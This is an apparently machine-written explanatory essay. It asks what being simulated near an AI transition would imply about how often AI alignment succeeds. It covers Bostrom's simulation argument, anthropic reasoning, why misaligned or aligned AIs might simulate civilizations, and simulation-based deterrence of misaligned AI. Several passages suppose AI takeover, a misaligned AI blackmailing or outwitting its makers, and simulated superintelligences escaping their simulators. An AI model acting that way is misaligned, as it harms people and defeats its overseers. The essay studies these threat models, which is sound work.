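# If we are simulated near an AI transition, what does that say about how AI transitions usually end?

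## What does it mean to be simulated near an AI transition?

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that the world we observe runs on a computer in some other world. If this is true, and our simulated civilization is about to build AI more capable than itself, could we infer whether the AI that civilizations build in the outside world usually keeps to its makers' values or departs from them?

Questions like this belong to anthropic reasoning, the study of what you can learn about the world from the fact that you exist and from where you find yourself in it. The starting point is the argument that led philosophers to take the simulation hypothesis seriously, which is mostly counting.

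### Counting simulated people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level of technology survive to reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics permits.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run significant numbers of simulations of their own history, or of variations on it.
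3. Almost everybody with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Call them the extinction option, the no-interest option and the simulation option.

The argument assumes that a computer that reproduces the workings of a brain in enough detail would have experiences, whatever it is made of. Bostrom takes this premise from the philosophy of mind as given. The argument also requires a lot of computing power. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might manage 10^42 operations per second, so it could run all of that history in about a millionth of a second. Multiplying Bostrom's own inputs gives about ten times more operations, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion. The physical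 surroundings add little computation, because the simulator can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks.

Now the counting. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, $f_I$ the fraction of those that care to run simulations, and $N$ the average number of histories that each interested civilization simulates. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the share of people who live in simulations is

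$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N}{f_P \, f_I \, N + 1}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 real civilizations. One in ten reaches maturity ($f_P = 0.1$), one in ten of those runs simulations ($f_I = 0.1$), and each of the ten that remain runs 1,000 of them ($N = 1{,}000$). That makes 10,000 simulated histories and 1,000 real ones, so about 91% of people live in a simulation. If $N$ is a million, the share is 99.99%. For the share to be a tenth of a percent with $N$ at a million, only about one civilization in a billion could run simulations. So unless $f_P$ or $f_I$ is extremely close to zero, the simulated share is close to one. In *A patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) reported a bug in the original version and offered two repairs, each of which keeps the conclusion.

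Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to turn the fraction of people who live in simulations into a probability that you live in one. If a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether experiences like yours are more common inside or outside them, then your credence that you live in one should be x. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that x% of the population carries and that has no noticeable effects. Until somebody sequences your genome, x% is the sensible credence that you carry it. The principle helps you guess which kind of observer you are once you know how many there are of each kind, but it doesn't help you estimate those numbers.

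The argument also doesn't show which of the three options is true. In 2003, Bostrom advised spreading credence roughly evenly over them. Harris notes in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom later defended a figure of about 20% for the simulation option. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gave it a "substantial probability" and declined to name a number.

### How an AI transition can end

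An AI transition is the period in which a civilization first builds AI more capable than itself, together with what that AI then does. For our purposes, it can end in three ways. It may leave an aligned successor, a civilization or an AI that still acts on the values of the species that built the AI. It may leave a misaligned successor, an AI that survives the transition and pursues goals its makers did not want. Or it may leave no successor, if extinction or permanent collapse leaves nobody who could run large simulations.

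The shares of real transitions that end with an aligned successor, a misaligned successor and no successor are q, m and x, which sum to 1. The opening question is about q, the base rate of alignment. "Aligned" describes only the relation between an AI and its makers. An AI perfectly loyal to the species that built it might not care about anyone else, including the people in its simulations.

These endings do not fit neatly into Bostrom's options. The 2003 paper summarizes the extinction option as the human species dying out before it becomes posthuman, and Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, restated it as almost all civilizations going extinct before technological maturity. If an AI takeover kills the AI's makers and the AI goes on to turn planets into computers, the extinction option looks true because the species has died out, but the AI could still run simulations on those computers.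 If most transitions end this way, the extinction option can hold in a universe full of simulated people.

That doesn't refute the trilemma, since "at least one of these" allows more than one. But people often infer from it that if AI kills us and everyone like us, we at least needn't worry about being in a simulation, and that inference fails. The fix is to count civilizations by whether they leave behind anything able to simulate. Say that out of 1,000 transitions, 50 end with an aligned successor, 650 with a misaligned one and 300 with none. Counting species that survive with their values intact gives 5%, while counting potential simulators gives q + m, or 70%. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) adopts something like this reading. In its version of the extinction option, we die out before anyone creates an AI powerful enough to run detailed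 simulations.

The same point came up earlier in writing on the Great Filter, which is whatever stops dead matter from turning into life that spreads visibly across space. People often suggest that AI is a large part of this filter. Lewis (2015) points out in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, following a remark by the economist Robin Hanson, that this can't be true of a hostile AI that expands. Such an AI would replace the civilization but would still spread visibly and last, and the filter has to explain why we see nothing like that.

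Bostrom's no-interest option also needs rethinking for misaligned AIs. He suggests that mature civilizations might never run simulations because they enforce an ethical ban or gradually lose the desire to. Both reasons describe how the descendants of people like us might change. A misaligned AI may never have had the ethics or the desire, so whether it runs simulations depends on whether they serve its goals.

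A short forum post, *AI-created simulations, nature of DOOM*, goes further and suggests that AI agents will eventually outnumber organic ones in any civilization, so whoever simulates us is probably an AI. That may be right, but an aligned successor can also be an AI, so we still wouldn't know the simulator's values.

The simulator's makers may not resemble us. Turchin and colleagues argue that we should count alien simulators along with our own descendants. If so, aliens could still simulate humans even if humans went extinct. Bostrom answers that our "home" civilization is by definition whichever one built the computer, but concedes that it is unclear how to estimate its similarity to us.

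### Why would the simulation be set now?

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on when the simulated people live, and would work equally well if they all lived in ancient Rome. The link to AI comes from *Why Now?*, a talk by Jaan Tallinn (2012), a programmer and investor who helped launch Skype.

Tallinn's talk follows Fred, a cartoon programmer who learns from television that an intelligence explosion is coming. In this scenario, computers will soon design better computers without human involvement, and the process will continue until it has converted the reachable universe into computing machinery. Programmers like Fred may determine how it goes, and Fred asks how likely anyone is to be in that position. Tallinn's conservative estimate is that the era after the explosion lasts at least a trillion trillion times longer than the era before it, yet we find ourselves just before the explosion.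 He compares this to a lottery, where you can be pleased if you win at odds of one in ten but have probably misunderstood the rules if you win at odds of 10^-60.

Tallinn suggests that our mistake is failing to count simulated moments. If superintelligences run large numbers of simulations of the run-up to intelligence explosions (Tallinn guessed that they do this to find one another), then a great many people live in such moments, and Fred's position is ordinary. This report uses "transition simulation" to mean a simulation that depicts a civilization approaching its AI transition and contains conscious observers who do not know that they are simulated.

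One can object that *somebody* has to live just before the explosion in the real world, and that those people will find it just as remarkable. Bostrom's reply to a closely related objection is that if simulated people with experiences like ours will vastly outnumber real ones, then almost everybody who guesses "I am one of the early, real ones" guesses wrong. That seems right, but it assumes the large number of simulations, whereas Tallinn wants to use our odd position as evidence *for* them. Bostrom is more guarded about the second kind of reasoning. In the FAQ, he allows that extremely prominent people might see being in a simulation as an explanation for their own specialness, and he calls the epistemology of such thoughts "murky".

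### Typical of what?

Much of the confusion comes from the idea of being typical. Philosophers have two main ways of making it precise, and Bostrom named both in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist in a group called your reference class, such as all humans or all conscious beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all *possible* observers, which makes worlds with more observers in your situation more probable.

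Bayes' rule in odds form helps show how they disagree. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Dividing each side of the odds by their sum gives probabilities. In an example from *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, odds of 3:4 become 3/7 and 4/7, or about 43% and 57%.

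The physicist Ken Olum (2000) discusses a version of the standard test case in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in a room, knowing all this, and then find that your room number is 10 or lower. How did the coin land?

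Under SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, because people exist either way, so the odds of heads to tails start at 1:1. A low room number is certain on heads and has a 1 in 100 chance on tails, so learning that yours is low multiplies the odds by 100 and leaves you about 99% sure of heads. Under SIA, waking up is evidence for tails, because a hundred times as many people wake up on tails, so the odds start at 1:100. Learning that your room number is low again multiplies the odds by 100, which brings them to 1:1.

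| | Odds of heads to tails on waking | After a room number of 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1:1 | 100:1 |
| SIA | 1:100 | 1:1 |

Olum sides with SIA, and asks how you would reason if an experimenter did the same thing with volunteers. If she draws people at random from a large pool, ten on heads or a thousand on tails, then finding yourself in a room is good evidence of tails, and everybody accepts the SIA numbers. If she had promised to include you however the coin fell, the SSA numbers would be correct. But she can make that promise to at most ten people, while in God's version everyone in the thousand rooms is entitled to reason the same way. So Olum thinks the random draw is the better model.

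SIA also has a consequence that is hard to accept. Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* illustrates it with the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers. Before anyone runs the experiment that would decide between them, the philosopher announces that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. SIA implies that the philosopher is right, which many people regard as a refutation of SIA. In *SIA greater than SSA, part 1*, Joe Carlsmith thinks this consequence is worth accepting because SSA's problems are worse.

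That trouble is the choice of reference class, the set of beings you might have been. In one of Olum's variants, God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are a human. If your reference class includes chimpanzees, you should be about 99% sure the coin landed heads, and if it doesn't, you should be 50% sure. It is very odd that your confidence about a coin toss should depend on whether chimpanzees are in your reference class.

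SSA and SIA do not always conflict. In Carlsmith's summary, SIA depends on the *number* of people in your situation, and SSA on their *fraction* of the reference class. Suppose there are ten people however a coin lands, with one wearing a red jacket on heads and all ten on tails. If you are wearing red, both methods give 10:1 odds for tails. They give different answers when the hypotheses being compared imply different total numbers of people, as hypotheses about AI transitions nearly always do. If most civilizations die out without a successor, there are far fewer simulators, and so probably far fewer people in our apparent position, than if most leave a successor of either kind.

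### Who runs it, how they end, how ours ends

Three questions are easy to confuse: who runs our simulation, how AI transitions usually end in base reality (the unsimulated world in which the outermost simulator runs), and how our own transition will end.

*Our Reality*, a 2025 forum post, goes through all three in one argument. It proposes that our world is being simulated by a paperclip maximizer, the stock name for a misaligned AI with a goal that humans would find worthless. The post argues that we will probably build such an AI, and that because humans are not very unusual as technological species, such AIs must be common. They would want to know what rivals they might meet in space, so they would simulate many civilizations like ours, and one of them is probably simulating us. Each step is somewhat plausible but needs support beyond the step before it. One commenter objected that aligned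 AIs expand through space too, and that a simulator who wants to know what it will meet needs an accurate sample. The commenter saw no reason to revise the probability of alignment in either direction.

Misaligned successors could run most simulations of AI transitions even if most real transitions end in alignment. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 real transitions end with an aligned successor that runs one transition simulation, and the other 100 end with a misaligned successor that runs 100. Aligned successors then run 900 simulations and misaligned ones run 10,000, so anyone inside one of these simulations should be about 92% confident that the simulator is misaligned. But they would be wrong to conclude that alignment usually fails, since it succeeds in 90% of real transitions.

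Bostrom observes that simulated civilizations might mature and run simulations themselves, so whoever simulates us may live in a simulation too. Even a confident answer about our simulator would then describe someone only one level up, possibly with several more levels between them and base reality.

How our own transition ends is a separate question, because a simulator can switch off a simulated transition but not a real one. Bostrom thought this likely if simulating a posthuman civilization takes too much computing power, and Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations to end once they have modelled either the arrival of superhuman AI or a catastrophe that comes first.

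From here on, we mostly assume that we live in a transition simulation and ask what that would imply about base reality. This is a big assumption. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, puts the chance that we are simulated at all somewhat below one half, whereas Xu concludes that anyone who accepts SIA should be nearly sure that we are. But the conditional question makes sense whatever the chance, and to answer it we first need some idea of who would simulate a civilization like ours, and why.

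## Why might a misaligned AI simulate civilizations like ours?

A misaligned AI probably wouldn't simulate people for sentimental reasons, so it would need a practical one. The usual suggestion is that it expects to deal with other AIs some day and wants to know what they will be like. We can call this the rival-mapping motive. The argument runs:

1. An AI that expands through space may meet other expanding AIs, or bargain with AIs it never meets. How it should prepare depends on what they want.
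2. Each of those AIs traces back to a species that evolved and then built it, or built its predecessor.
3. Evolution produces a much narrower range of minds than engineering could, so sampling the species is easier than sampling all possible AIs.
4. The AI therefore simulates many species up to the point where they build AI, and looks at what they are about to build.

If enough AIs do this, most people who find themselves near an AI transition are in one of these simulations.

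### Versions of the argument

The superintelligences in Tallinn's talk want to communicate. Travelling to find one another wastes energy, and light signals can't reach the most distant parts of the universe, so each superintelligence simulates the others and talks to the copies. It finds them with a tree search. It simulates one history until a superintelligence appears, then backs up a little, changes something and runs forward again. This way, it computes each stretch of shared history only once.

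Suppose history forks in two at each of ten steps before the superintelligence arrives, which gives 1,024 different endings. Simulating every history separately would take 10,240 steps. Simulating them as a tree, where shared steps run only once, takes 2,046, and about half of those are at the last step. This is Tallinn's explanation for why many simulated people would live just before the transition. But if the tree forks every second, nearly all simulated moments fall within the last minute, and we seem to be further away than that. The explanation works for us only if the forks are months or years apart, which Tallinn doesn't argue for.

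Turchin and colleagues describe "singularity simulations", which test how the arrival of self-improving AI turns out under different starting conditions. An AI might use them to estimate what other AIs the universe contains, how many of those would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, and which would make good partners for acausal trade. Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who can't communicate, in which each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. Turchin and colleagues also describe "Fermi simulations". Any civilization that sees no aliens may wonder why, and could simulate other civilizations to find out how common they are. The people in such a simulation needn't be copies of anyone. Earth might never have existed outside the simulation, and we might be the result of an alien intelligence trying new starting conditions for evolution.

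Neither version requires a misaligned simulator. *Our Reality*, which Turchin wrote with J. Miller, proposes one. Its simulator is a paperclip maximizer that wants to know, before it meets other AIs, how much to spend on military capacity, how to avoid destructive conflicts, and whom it could trade with. It gives extra weight to civilizations that arise early, because their AIs will hold more of the universe by the time it meets them. To save computing power, it fakes most of the cosmos and human history, and perhaps many of the people. Unlike Tallinn's superintelligences, it prefers to stop the simulation before the simulated civilization's AI gets going, since a simulated superintelligence might be dangerous and real ones might see the simulation as a hostile act. Turchin and Miller therefore predict that our simulation will end or reset once we lose control to an AI or make sure that we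 never build one.

The thesis depends on the earlier claims that species like ours often build paperclip maximizers and that these maximizers then study their rivals. It also depends on the premise that we should expect to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most observers like us.

Miller and Turchin also list many features of our world that the thesis would explain, but I put little weight on most of them. They count both the complexity of the world and the simplicity of its physics in favour of the thesis, while conceding that the two point in opposite directions. Most of the others, such as our nearness to the transition and the absence of aliens, would fit any simulator that was mapping rivals, whatever its values. Only a couple, mainly the amount of suffering in our world and the apparent recklessness of our species, bear on whether the simulator is misaligned, and both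 need separate treatment.

The post is more cautious than its title and ends with eight reasons it might be wrong. Two are that we aren't in a simulation and that we won't build a paperclip maximizer. A third is that an infinite universe may contain infinitely many observers like us in every kind of situation, which would undermine an argument based on counting them. A fourth is that there may be a huge number of simulations of people like us run for other purposes. The remaining four concern the motive for simulating us: rivals may be too rare to matter, game theory may make all superintelligences predictable to one another, direct calculation may work better than simulation, and efficient simulations may contain nobody conscious.

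### Are there enough rivals?

The best-known estimate of how common expanding civilizations are comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021). It assumes that life has to get through several "hard steps", developments so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ such steps within time $T$ grows as $T^n$, so advanced life is much more likely on planets that stay habitable for longer. On this model, over 99% of advanced life should appear later than we did, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

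Hanson and colleagues suggest that we are early because civilizations face a deadline. "Grabby" civilizations expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and stop new civilizations from appearing there, so a civilization can see an empty sky only if it appears before the space fills. They fit their model to the history of life on Earth, our present date and the absence of visible alien empires. The fitted model implies that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

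That would give an expanding AI many neighbours. It would also explain our earliness without a simulation, so earliness gives Miller and Turchin's argument little support. But the estimate depends on the hard-steps model and on treating our date as typical of when grabby civilizations begin. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues for pessimism about how common technological civilizations are. It accepts that grabby aliens could provide a way to avoid this conclusion, but finds this in tension with the usual assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers it "arguably not even likely" that the observable universe contains other civilizations.

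*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a survey that found no obvious cases of a civilization turning much of its galaxy's starlight into waste heat. This is evidence against conspicuous empires, but the survey could have missed machines that expand quietly.

But I think an AI could have this motive even if rivals are rare. Suppose an AI expects to hold 100,000 galaxies and cares only about how much it holds. It sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a rival, and thinks that good information about rivals would then save it 1% of its territory. The information is worth $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 100{,}000 = 1$ galaxy to the AI, and a galaxy's resources could run a lot of simulations.

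A misaligned AI might have this motive even if it never meets another civilization. Bostrom thinks astronomical evidence suggests that the universe is infinite or extremely large. If so, advanced civilizations exist somewhere, even if none is within reach. They might still coordinate by modelling one another's choices and acting on what they expect the others to do, which is called acausal trade. A commenter on the forum post *Are we so good to simulate* considers simulations for this purpose likely and guesses that perhaps half of them would resemble our situation, but warns that the uncertainty is massive. Whether acausal trade makes sense is disputed. If it doesn't, the motive depends on physical encounters.

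### What the makers reveal about the AI

The simulator ultimately wants to learn about the AI that a species builds. The claim that evolved minds are easier to sample seems right, but sampling them is a useful shortcut only if the simulator can infer a lot about an AI's goals from its makers' minds.

A simulation that stops just before the AI transition would reveal most of what matters about an aligned rival, because the rival's goals are its makers' values. It may not reveal as much about a misaligned rival, because a misaligned AI by definition has goals its makers didn't want. You could know everything about human psychology and still not know whether our AI would end up wanting paperclips or something stranger. So the method works best on aligned rivals, but the paperclip thesis assumes that most rivals are misaligned.

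A commenter on *Our Reality* makes a similar complaint, comparing the project to studying human psychology by looking at our single-celled ancestors. The commenter suggests that anyone preparing for a war with an unknown superintelligence would do better to build weapons and study game theory.

The simulator could run the simulation a little longer, through the AI's training and first actions. This would at least show what kind of AI results, but it would bring back the danger that Miller and Turchin wanted to avoid. Alternatively, makers and misaligned AIs may be more closely connected than they seem. Bostrom raises the possibility that almost all alignment failures, across all civilizations, produce AIs that are "misaligned" in the same direction. If so, a misaligned AI could learn a good deal about its misaligned rivals by examining itself, and would have less need to simulate anyone.

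### Would it need conscious people?

A misaligned AI might run simulations even if it could learn most of what it wanted to know by abstract reasoning. A superintelligence might be able to work out which AIs evolved species tend to build from general principles of evolution, economics and computer science, much as we predict how a bridge will behave without modelling its atoms. The commenter who expects trade simulations accepts that most of the useful information would come from such reasoning. But each method has diminishing returns, so once the AI has thought about the question for long enough, it may learn more from a few detailed simulations than from a few more theorems, particularly if the simulations reveal mistakes in the theory.

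Coarse simulation is a more serious alternative. Several commenters on *Our Reality* point out that engineers simulate cars and aircraft without simulating molecules, and that an AI could run many orders of magnitude more simulations if it simplified the people too. Others reply that the AI could simplify everything except people's brains, because it would be running the simulation to learn what people decide. An event as small as an assassin's bullet missing its target might change who is in charge when the AI arrives, so a crude model could predict the outcome incorrectly.

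It matters for us whether the model is conscious. Bostrom assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences if it were copied in fine enough detail, such as neuron by neuron, but not that a program has experiences merely because it behaves like a person. A rival-mapping AI only needs the behaviour. If it can predict our decisions with a model much simpler than a neuron-by-neuron copy, we can't tell from Bostrom's premise whether that model is conscious.

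Turchin and colleagues consider what follows if simulating consciousness takes a lot of computation and is useless to the simulator. Most simulated people would then have no experiences, and your being conscious would be evidence that you are not simulated. They also note that the right kind of computation may produce consciousness automatically, in which case an AI that simulates people to make accurate predictions would create conscious ones whether or not it cares about them. Nobody knows which is right. I think this is the biggest uncertainty about this motive, and more thinking about aliens won't resolve it.

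In an intermediate case, the simulator might model in detail only the people who can affect the outcome, and everyone else crudely. Turchin and colleagues put the number of people working to prevent global catastrophes at around a thousand, and suggest that these might be the only conscious people in a Fermi simulation. If so, each run has conscious counterparts of those thousand people and of none of the other eight billion. A researcher at a leading AI company could still reason that most people in their position are simulated. A dentist couldn't reason this way, because runs of this kind contain no conscious dentists. Since the dentist is conscious, they are either in base reality or in a simulation that models more people in detail.

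### What it would cost

The computing power a simulation needs depends almost entirely on its level of detail. Turchin and colleagues estimate 10^15 to 10^20 operations per second for one human mind and over 10^80 for every atom in the observable universe. An AI simulating civilizations to learn about its rivals would use far less than the second figure.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) guesses what share of their computing advanced civilizations might devote to simulating planets that are about to colonize space. It supposes that one part in 10,000 goes to simulations of the past, and that 1% of these depict the period just before colonization, a natural one to study because so much depends on it. That gives one part in a million, though the essay stresses that the true share could be close to 100% or below 10^-15. The essay measures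 computing by how much sentience it contains and counts every kind of simulator, but we can still use its range to see how much simulation would be feasible.

Simulating the brains of eight billion people for thirty years would take a little under 10^36 operations, using Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 operations per second for each brain. The planet-sized computer he describes would perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could run the whole simulation in less than a millionth of a second.

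| Share of one planet-sized computer | Time per simulated transition | Runs in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | about 1 second | about 3 × 10^16 |
| 10^-15 | about 30 years | about 30 million |

So even if every simulation includes a full population of conscious people, this tiny share is enough to simulate 30 million transitions, and the AI may have thousands of galaxies to use.

However, needing few resources isn't enough reason to run a simulation. *Are we so good to simulate* points out that an advanced civilization could do astronomically many things that need few resources, and with finite resources it will do only a few of them. An AI with a single goal, such as making paperclips, should be especially selective, since it can't use the same resources directly for that goal. It should stop running simulations when what it would learn from the next one is worth less than the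 resources required.

If the AI wants to know what share of species build a certain kind of AI, it can estimate that share to within about one percentage point from a random sample of 10,000 runs, or to within a tenth of a point from a million. The total could be much larger, because the AI may want separate estimates for many kinds of species, or care about rare and dangerous rivals that turn up once in a million runs. But mapping doesn't obviously require an unlimited number of runs.

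Even if few misaligned AIs act on this motive, most people like us could be in simulations, provided that the simulations contain conscious people like us. If each AI that acts on it does 10,000 full-scale runs, simulated transitions outnumber real ones as long as more than one real transition in 10,000 produces such an AI.

### Aligned AIs have rivals too

None of this gives us a reason to think the simulator is misaligned. If a species builds an AI that does exactly what the species wants, and they spread through space together, they too may run into a paperclip maximizer in a billion years. They need to decide how many resources to put into defence, they would like to avoid pointless wars, and they could gain from trade. Every use that Miller and Turchin give for the simulations applies to them too, and the grabby civilizations in Hanson's model can have any values.

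*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, Miller and Turchin's open letter to the AI supposedly simulating us, argues that it should treat us well partly because it may one day meet alien AIs that protect the species that built them, and those AIs might judge it by its record. If such aligned AIs exist for a paperclip maximizer to study, they also have a reason to study paperclip maximizers.

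The problem is more basic than a missed case, because the thesis relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources, safety and information. This lets us guess that a paperclip maximizer would want to know about its rivals, even though we know nothing else about it. But if nearly every agent has this motive, we can infer little from it about the simulator's values.

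If aligned and misaligned successors are equally likely to map their rivals, and run equally many simulations when they do, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the odds of a misaligned simulator over an aligned one are the same as the odds for successors in general. Suppose that of 1,000 real transitions, 650 leave a misaligned successor and 50 an aligned one. Then the simulator is misaligned with probability 650/700, or about 93%. If the two numbers are swapped, the probability is about 7%. Both results come from the assumption about how transitions end, and the motive for simulating doesn't change them. The paperclip thesis gets its paperclip maximizer from the premise that species like ours usually build one, so somebody who accepts the thesis on those grounds can't also use it as evidence that alignment usually fails.

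To get further, we would need a reason why one side does *more* mapping than the other.

Misaligned AIs may expand more than aligned civilizations. An AI that wants as much as possible of something has no reason to stop at its home galaxy, whereas people might decide that they have enough. Hanson and colleagues remark that it may be desirable for our descendants not to become grabby. A civilization that stays at home has fewer borders to worry about, although an expanding civilization could still reach it. Aligned civilizations may also have ethical objections to creating people who suffer.

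Caution could also keep aligned AIs from simulating other civilizations. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on AI safety, advises designers to build the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien civilizations. A simulated hostile superintelligence might escape or blackmail the AI simulating it, and the AI might harm conscious beings while modelling them. The page says that a sufficiently advanced AI would otherwise naturally think about aliens, for instance when wondering why it sees no sign of them. So an AI built by careless makers might model its rivals when one built by careful makers wouldn't. But the advice applies only until the makers are extremely confident that the AI is robust and shares their values. An aligned successor has billions of years to reach that confidence, so I expect this difference to fade.

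Turchin and colleagues describe other simulations that would specifically serve either a misaligned AI or an aligned one. A young misaligned AI might simulate its makers in order to outwit or blackmail them, which Turchin and colleagues think would take between ten and a few thousand runs. A benevolent AI might simulate misaligned AIs together with the humans who build them, so that a real misaligned AI could never be sure it wasn't in a simulation and would be afraid to harm anybody. It might take trillions of these simulations to be convincing. These numbers are guesses, and a misaligned AI might not be deterred, but they suggest that aligned AIs could have more reason than misaligned ones to simulate AI transitions.

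## Why might an aligned civilization simulate its AI transition, and would its ethics allow it?

An aligned successor could want to map its rivals for the same reasons as a paperclip maximizer. It would also have motives from its makers. People care about their past, relatives who have died and strangers in trouble, and an AI that acts on their values would too. Depending on the motive, it might need one simulation or trillions.

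### History, the dead and philosophy

The simulations in Bostrom's original argument depict the simulators' own history. A civilization that got through its AI transition would have good reason to study that period, if only to learn how close it came to failing. Turchin and colleagues report the philosopher Preston Greene's view that a large share of simulations will rerun history from different starting conditions. They don't estimate how many. If each change took 10,000 runs, as in the rival-mapping example, testing a thousand turning points would take ten million runs.

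A misaligned AI has the same history and might study it to understand its origins, but it would stop once the answers were no longer useful. People still write books about the Roman Republic without expecting to use what they learn.

Bringing back the dead would take far fewer simulations. A future AI would gather whatever traces people left, simulate the whole world they lived in, and fill the gaps in the record at random. The people inside would live out their lives as before and then wake up somewhere better. Turchin and colleagues think the AI would have to do this only once. The purpose requires the simulated people to be conscious, but one run adds almost nothing to the total number of simulations. However, if the AI wanted you to be much more likely to find yourself in a resurrection than in somebody else's experiment, it would have to run enough resurrections to outnumber the experiments.

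An aligned AI might also simulate people to find out what its makers valued. If nobody can write human values down precisely, the makers could tell the AI to do whatever humans would endorse after long reflection, and the AI could simulate that reflection. Turchin and colleagues expect this to take only a few simulations.

Entertainment could account for many more simulations. If every person gets a private simulated world, and many choose historical ones, there would be billions. Miller and Turchin doubt that we live in one of these, because people who play games set in the past are kings more often than peasants, and because our history has many plotlines that go nowhere and nothing like parental controls to prevent genocide. Their doubt seems right, at least for people whose lives would be dull to play.

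A commenter on *Our Reality* suggests that our simulators are trying to solve philosophy. A civilization that has mastered engineering may still not know what is right or what rational choice requires, and it has only its own intellectual history to learn from. It might worry that its approach is mistaken but so attractive that nobody who has discovered it can see what is wrong with it. The commenter compares this to analytic and continental philosophers, who mostly can't appreciate each other's work. The simulators could let other civilizations think independently, look for ideas they themselves had missed, and check whether all sufficiently advanced civilizations arrive at the same values.

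This needn't take many runs. If one civilization in a hundred reaches some important view that the simulators lack, 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Another commenter objected that it makes little sense to create many worlds that do philosophy badly when the simulators could share what they know. The first commenter replied that perhaps the simulators do share it in most simulations, those soon reach dead ends, and we are in one that gets no help.

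This motive suits aligned successors better than a paperclip maximizer, which has no moral questions to settle, although any AI might want the right theory of rational choice. But the motive doesn't explain why the simulation would be set now. Ancient Athens would work just as well, and the simulators would have to run the simulation long past our AI transition to learn our conclusions.

### Simulations as a deterrent

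Deterrence explains why a civilization would simulate its AI transition in particular, because it works only if the simulation contains a newly built misaligned AI. Rolf Nelson proposed the idea on a mailing list in 2007 and developed it on a blog, whose entries include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007).

In Nelson's main example, Alice can build an AI that shares human values, while Bob would build a dangerous one by mistake. Nobody knows which of them is which, so they toss a coin to decide who builds the AI. Before the toss, they announce that if the winner's AI shares human values, it will simulate the dangerous AI the loser would have built, show it exactly what it would have seen, and cut off its reward unless it treats people well. Bob's AI then can't tell whether Bob won or it is in Alice's simulation. Suppose taking over the world is worth 1 to it if it disregards people and 0.999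 if it leaves them alone. If it assigns probability $p$ to being in the simulation, disregarding people has an expected value of only $1 - p$, so it should leave them alone whenever $p$ is more than 0.001.

The entry's title refers to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the paper, a villain learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that the villain should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

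Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, replaces the punishment with a payment. The proposal works like this:

1. An aligned civilization simulates societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that can take over the world but hasn't yet made itself much smarter.
2. When a misaligned AI takes over in a simulation, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent other dangerous AIs, leave the humans alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before trying to find out whether its world is real.
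3. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in their own world. If it fails, they stop it, and it can expect a server to run on at best.

An AI that spares humanity loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a test. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare humanity if $10p > 1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that it is in a test. This holds when $p$ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

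In the earlier mix of 1,000 real transitions, 50 end with aligned successors and 650 with misaligned ones. If each aligned successor runs one test, there are 50 tests and 650 real takeovers, so $p$ is about 7%, which is too low to deter the AI. If each runs two, $p$ is about 13%, which is enough. In general, each aligned successor has to run more than $m/(10q)$ tests. If only one transition in a million ended in alignment and 65% still ended in misalignment, each aligned successor would need about 65,000 tests. Even if every tested AI passed, this would take 650,000 planets, which a civilization with thousands of galaxies could easily spare. So the rarer alignment is, the more of these simulations each aligned successor has reason to run.

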